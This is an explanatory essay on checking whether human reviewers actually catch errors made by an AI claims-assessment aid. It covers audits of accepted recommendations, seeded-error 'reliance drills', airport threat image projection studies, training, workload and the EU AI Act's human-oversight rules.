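The insurer can still use the log to see which types of claim reviewers override the aid on, how often supervisors reverse those overrides, and whether some reviewers never override anything. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns of "fictional human oversight", in which a person formally reviews an AI's output but cannot in practice judge it independently. The paper recommends looking at the quality of overrides, how often people escalate cases, reports of near misses, and whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. But checking the quality of overrides doesn't cover the recommendations people accepted, so the insurer has to examine those separately.

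### A monitoring procedure

The insurer could monitor its reviewers in four steps:

1. Record a first judgement where possible. On a random tenth of claims, the screen could hide the recommendation until the reviewer has entered a decision. Doing this on every claim would change the way of working that the insurer wants to measure.
2. Have a second person review a random sample of accepted claims, without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision.
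3. Seed known errors, with safeguards that stop any of them from reaching a customer.
4. Track which of the necessary documents reviewers open and how long they spend on them. A fall in either is an early warning, though people can also open a document without taking it in.

The second and third steps both estimate how many errors get through. An audit finds the aid's real mistakes but has to cover many claims to find a few. Seeding provides enough errors for an estimate, but they may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

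### Auditing accepted claims

Suppose a reviewer overrides 40 of 1,000 recommendations, all with good reason, and accepts the other 960, 10 of which are wrong. An audit of 100 accepted recommendations has about a one-in-three chance of finding none of those errors. Even if the audit finds none, there could be as many as 26 missed errors among the 960.

A larger audit gives a rough catch rate. If the second person reviews 240 of the accepted claims and finds three errors, the best estimate is that the reviewer missed 12 errors and caught 40 of 52, or 77%. The number missed could plausibly be from 4 to about 32, so the catch rate could be from about 56% to 91%.

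Auditing the most doubtful claims first finds more errors for the same work. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) proposes a method that uses an AI's confidence to decide which of its decisions a person should check. Its aim is to audit as few decisions as possible while keeping the share of errors that escape below a chosen limit. That share is

Err(*T*) = *u*<sub>*T*</sub> / *n*<sub>*T*</sub>

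where *n*<sub>*T*</sub> is the expected number of errors in *T* decisions and *u*<sub>*T*</sub> is the expected number in decisions that nobody audits.

In the earlier example, 100 low-confidence claims contain 41 of the aid's 50 errors. Auditing only those claims misses nine errors, or 18%. To cut that to 10%, the insurer would also have to audit about 400 of the other 900 claims at random, which should catch four more errors. Whatever its target, it needs some random audits, because otherwise it would never learn that the aid had started making mistakes with high confidence.

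The formula counts every error in an audited case as caught. If auditors catch only 60% of the errors in the cases they audit, those 500 audits would leave 23 of the 50 errors (46%) undetected. An auditor who can see the recommendation may be as inclined to accept it as the first reviewer was, so the second step hides it.

### Seeding errors without harming anyone

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) call an error deliberately placed in someone's normal work a *reliance drill*. They compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. An organisation chooses the errors, assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks for harm, and then helps people who missed the errors. In their medical example, an AI drafts doctors' replies to patients and puts a small but important mistake into about one email in a thousand.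 The software blocks the altered email during the drill, and doctors can suspend drills when a patient needs an urgent reply.

The claims office could most safely seed errors in copies of closed claims, with the names and dates changed. If it alters the recommendation on a live claim, the payment system should hold the payment and the letter until a second person has decided the claim from the file. The hold should apply whether or not the reviewer catches the error, and the insurer should test it before the first drill. Hunter and colleagues advise against drills in live work where a mistake could be catastrophic, as in nuclear command and control. Staff in such jobs should encounter seeded errors only in a training environment.

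Hunter and colleagues warn that drills may also make staff anxious about being tricked, lead them to reject good advice, or drive them to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. They recommend debriefing staff after each drill and responding mildly to a first failure.

One failed drill is weak evidence of over-reliance, because even a reviewer who catches 90% of errors will fail about one drill in ten. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone, and a drill can't show what the person would have done alone. They propose a randomised trial with about 150 medical students to test whether drills reduce over-reliance, but they report no results.

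### How many seeded errors are enough

If a reviewer catches 4 of 10 seeded errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anything from about 17% to 69%. If the reviewer catches 40 of 100, the range narrows to about 31–50%. These are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion. With *p* as the share caught, *n* as the number of seeded errors and *z* as 1.96, the limits are

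[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The table assumes that 1% of claims contain a seeded error and that each claim takes six minutes.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval | Claims needed | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 17–69% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 20 | 28–54% | 5,000 | 500 |
| 100 | 40 | 31–50% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 160 | 35–45% | 40,000 | 4,000 |

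One full-time reviewer would take about six months to see 100 seeded errors, or about five years at the medical example's rate of one in a thousand. Twenty reviewers could see five each within two weeks, so the insurer can assess the office as a whole long before it can judge any individual. The office-wide interval would be somewhat wider than the one in the table, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

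Ranking individual reviewers on ten errors each would mostly reflect chance. Two reviewers who each have a true catch rate of 60% would differ by at least two in the number of errors they caught about half the time.

### Fake threats at airport security

Airport baggage screeners have worked with seeded tests for years. *Threat image projection* inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, usually on 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the image again with the fake threat removed. Screeners know that the system tests them, but not on which bags.

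Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the proportion of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. In periods when screeners detected fewer than 90% of the fakes, about 100 fakes per person gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. The researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score affects a screener's job, and reaching that level took about 1.7 times as many fakes. As average scores rose over the four years, screeners became harder to tell apart, and the number of fakes needed for a reliability of 0.7 increased from 93 to 189 per person.

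Screeners' scores on fake threats also predicted how well they detected real ones. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry prohibited items through security, and screeners found 79% of them. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on fakes had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item. But screeners detected a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so someone who scores 90% on fakes will probably catch fewer than 90% of real threats.

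Some fakes are easy to spot because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that poorly aligned objects, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in a tray, appeared in almost one image in six. They estimated that without these clues, screeners at the airport would miss 12.8% of the fakes instead of 11.7%. A seeded claim could be similarly easy to spot if its recommendation were worded differently from the aid's usual text.

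It is less clear that fake threats make screeners better at their job. Average detection rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had just learned to recognise the stored images. They had no comparison group without fake threats and no usable data on false alarms. The X-ray machines also had no automatic explosive detection, so the screeners were not following or overriding a computer's advice. The study is good evidence that fake threats can measure vigilance in live work, but not that they reduce automation bias.

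Buser and colleagues also warn that feedback can mislead. Screeners who only ever see fake threats may assume that a bag is safe once they learn from the system that it contains no fake. Similarly, a claims reviewer who suspects an error might conclude that the recommendation was right after learning that no error was planted in the case.

The results are useful only if someone collects them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2016) found that airports were not sending all their results to the national database, because software was incompatible and results were not uploaded automatically. This limited how much the agency responsible for screening could use the results to improve training.

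AI companies have a similar problem with reviewing the work of their own AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that the companies report the share of planted flaws that get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. According to the paper, no company has publicly shared a comparable test of its human reviewers.

### Training people on the aid's failures

Seeing an aid fail affects people more than being told that it can. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid miss faults, while the others were only told that it might. The first group relied less on the alarms and made fewer errors of omission. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others and made just as many errors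 of commission.

In a 2008 experiment, two of the same researchers and another colleague also exposed people to rare failures while training them on a process-control simulation, again with 24 participants. They measured how much of the information needed to verify the aid's recommendations each person looked up. Those who had seen failures in training checked more thoroughly, though not completely. People who followed wrong advice tended to have checked it poorly, but poor checking did not always lead people to follow wrong advice. Because the experiment was so small, it is better evidence that training improves checking than that training prevents wrong decisions.

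The first experiment suggests that people learn to watch for the kind of failure they have already seen. A claims reviewer who has seen the aid overlook an altered invoice may start looking for fraud but be no more careful about its recommendations to pay. Training should therefore include both silent failures and wrong recommendations, with the evidence against them in different documents.

Training people on an AI's failures can also make them rely on it too little. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested a training exercise on 234 people who identified fake reviews with an AI's help. The exercise had them look for mistakes in the AI's advice and explanations. People who saw the AI's weaknesses early in the exercise underestimated its performance and relied on it less. A reviewer trained mainly on the claims aid's mistakes could underestimate it too, so the trainer should also show ordinary claims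 and say that the aid is right on 95% of them.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic. It concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as beginners. The AI-trained physicians' poor results with flawed advice are consistent with that conclusion. But training can be worthwhile even if it doesn't prevent every error, and it seems to work better when people see the aid fail than when they are only told about failures. Planting errors in live work could continue the training if reviewers learn soon afterwards which ones they missed.

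### Workload, targets and loss of skill

A throughput target can make thorough checking impossible. Suppose a reviewer needs six minutes to read a claim properly and one minute to approve it unread. With a target of 10 claims an hour, the reviewer can read them all. At 15 an hour, the reviewer has an average of four minutes per claim and can read at most 60% of them. At 20 an hour, the reviewer can read at most 40%. If an office raises the target from 10 to 15 and then finds more missed errors, retraining its reviewers won't give them the two extra minutes they need per claim.

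Performance can also decline during a shift. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA, describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload began to detect fewer fake threats after ten minutes. Their detection rate fell by 2% at first, then faster as the shift went on. The newsletter also reports that breaks generally restore attention. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes. Reading claims is slower and more varied than screening bags, so the same schedule may not suit it. The insurer could compare how many seeded errors its reviewers catch in the first and last hours of the day.

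Reviewers who rarely decide a claim alone may also become worse at it. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments with a simulated life-support system, students who had used the most automated aid had trouble going back to managing faults by hand. They had only a few hours of practice, so the experiments do not show how years of assisted work would affect an experienced assessor. A trial that estimated Wang and Baiocchi's *skilling* effect would measure this directly.

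The first step of the monitoring procedure offers some protection against loss of skill, because reviewers practice without the aid when they decide every tenth claim before seeing the recommendation. If their accuracy on those claims falls from one quarter to the next while the mix of claims stays the same, they may be losing skill. New staff need more of this practice, since they may never have learned to assess a claim without the aid.

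### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page describes automation bias as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". People who oversee such a system must be able to remain aware of this tendency and to interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system.

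These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. The Commission's text of Article 14 predates the amendment, so companies should check the current wording. An insurer would also have to establish whether its claims aid counts as high-risk.

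*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a checklist for companies that use language models to select job applicants. The checklist covers whether the interface is designed to reduce automation bias, whether more than one person oversees each case, whether overseers can override the system outside a predefined set of exceptions, and whether their disagreements with the AI are used in later updates. A company could meet every item even if its recruiters missed most of the AI's errors.

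Critics also question whether people can do what the law expects. Sterz and colleagues summarise the objection, drawing largely on Green's analysis of 41 policy documents from around the world. Companies often introduce an AI because they expect it to decide better than their staff, then appoint the same staff to correct it. There is little evidence that people can do this reliably, and their presence may mainly make a flawed system look acceptable. Green proposes requiring evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

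The main reply is that oversight sometimes works, as when the child-welfare staff noticed faulty risk scores, and that an organisation can test whether it works in a particular job. Sterz and colleagues add a fourth condition, *fitting intentions*, to the three they set for moral responsibility. A reviewer with the power, knowledge and self-control to stop a wrong payment must also want to stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe, which an organisation can measure.

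Gaube and colleagues' standard is harder to meet than Article 14's list of abilities. In the earlier comparison of two claims screens, reviewers overrode 44% of wrong recommendations, but they also overrode so many right ones that they cost the insurer more than following every recommendation would have. They knew the aid could be wrong and were able and willing to override it, yet their oversight failed by that standard. The insurer could have discovered this only by counting both the wrong recommendations reviewers accepted and the right ones they overrode.

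Gaube and colleagues also argue that oversight needs several layers. Reviewers correct single decisions as they are made. Others look for patterns across many decisions and change the aid or the job, and compliance staff enforce the rules. If audits and seeded errors show that reviewers can't catch a certain kind of error even with enough time, the insurer has to fix the aid, send those claims to specialists or stop using the aid for them.
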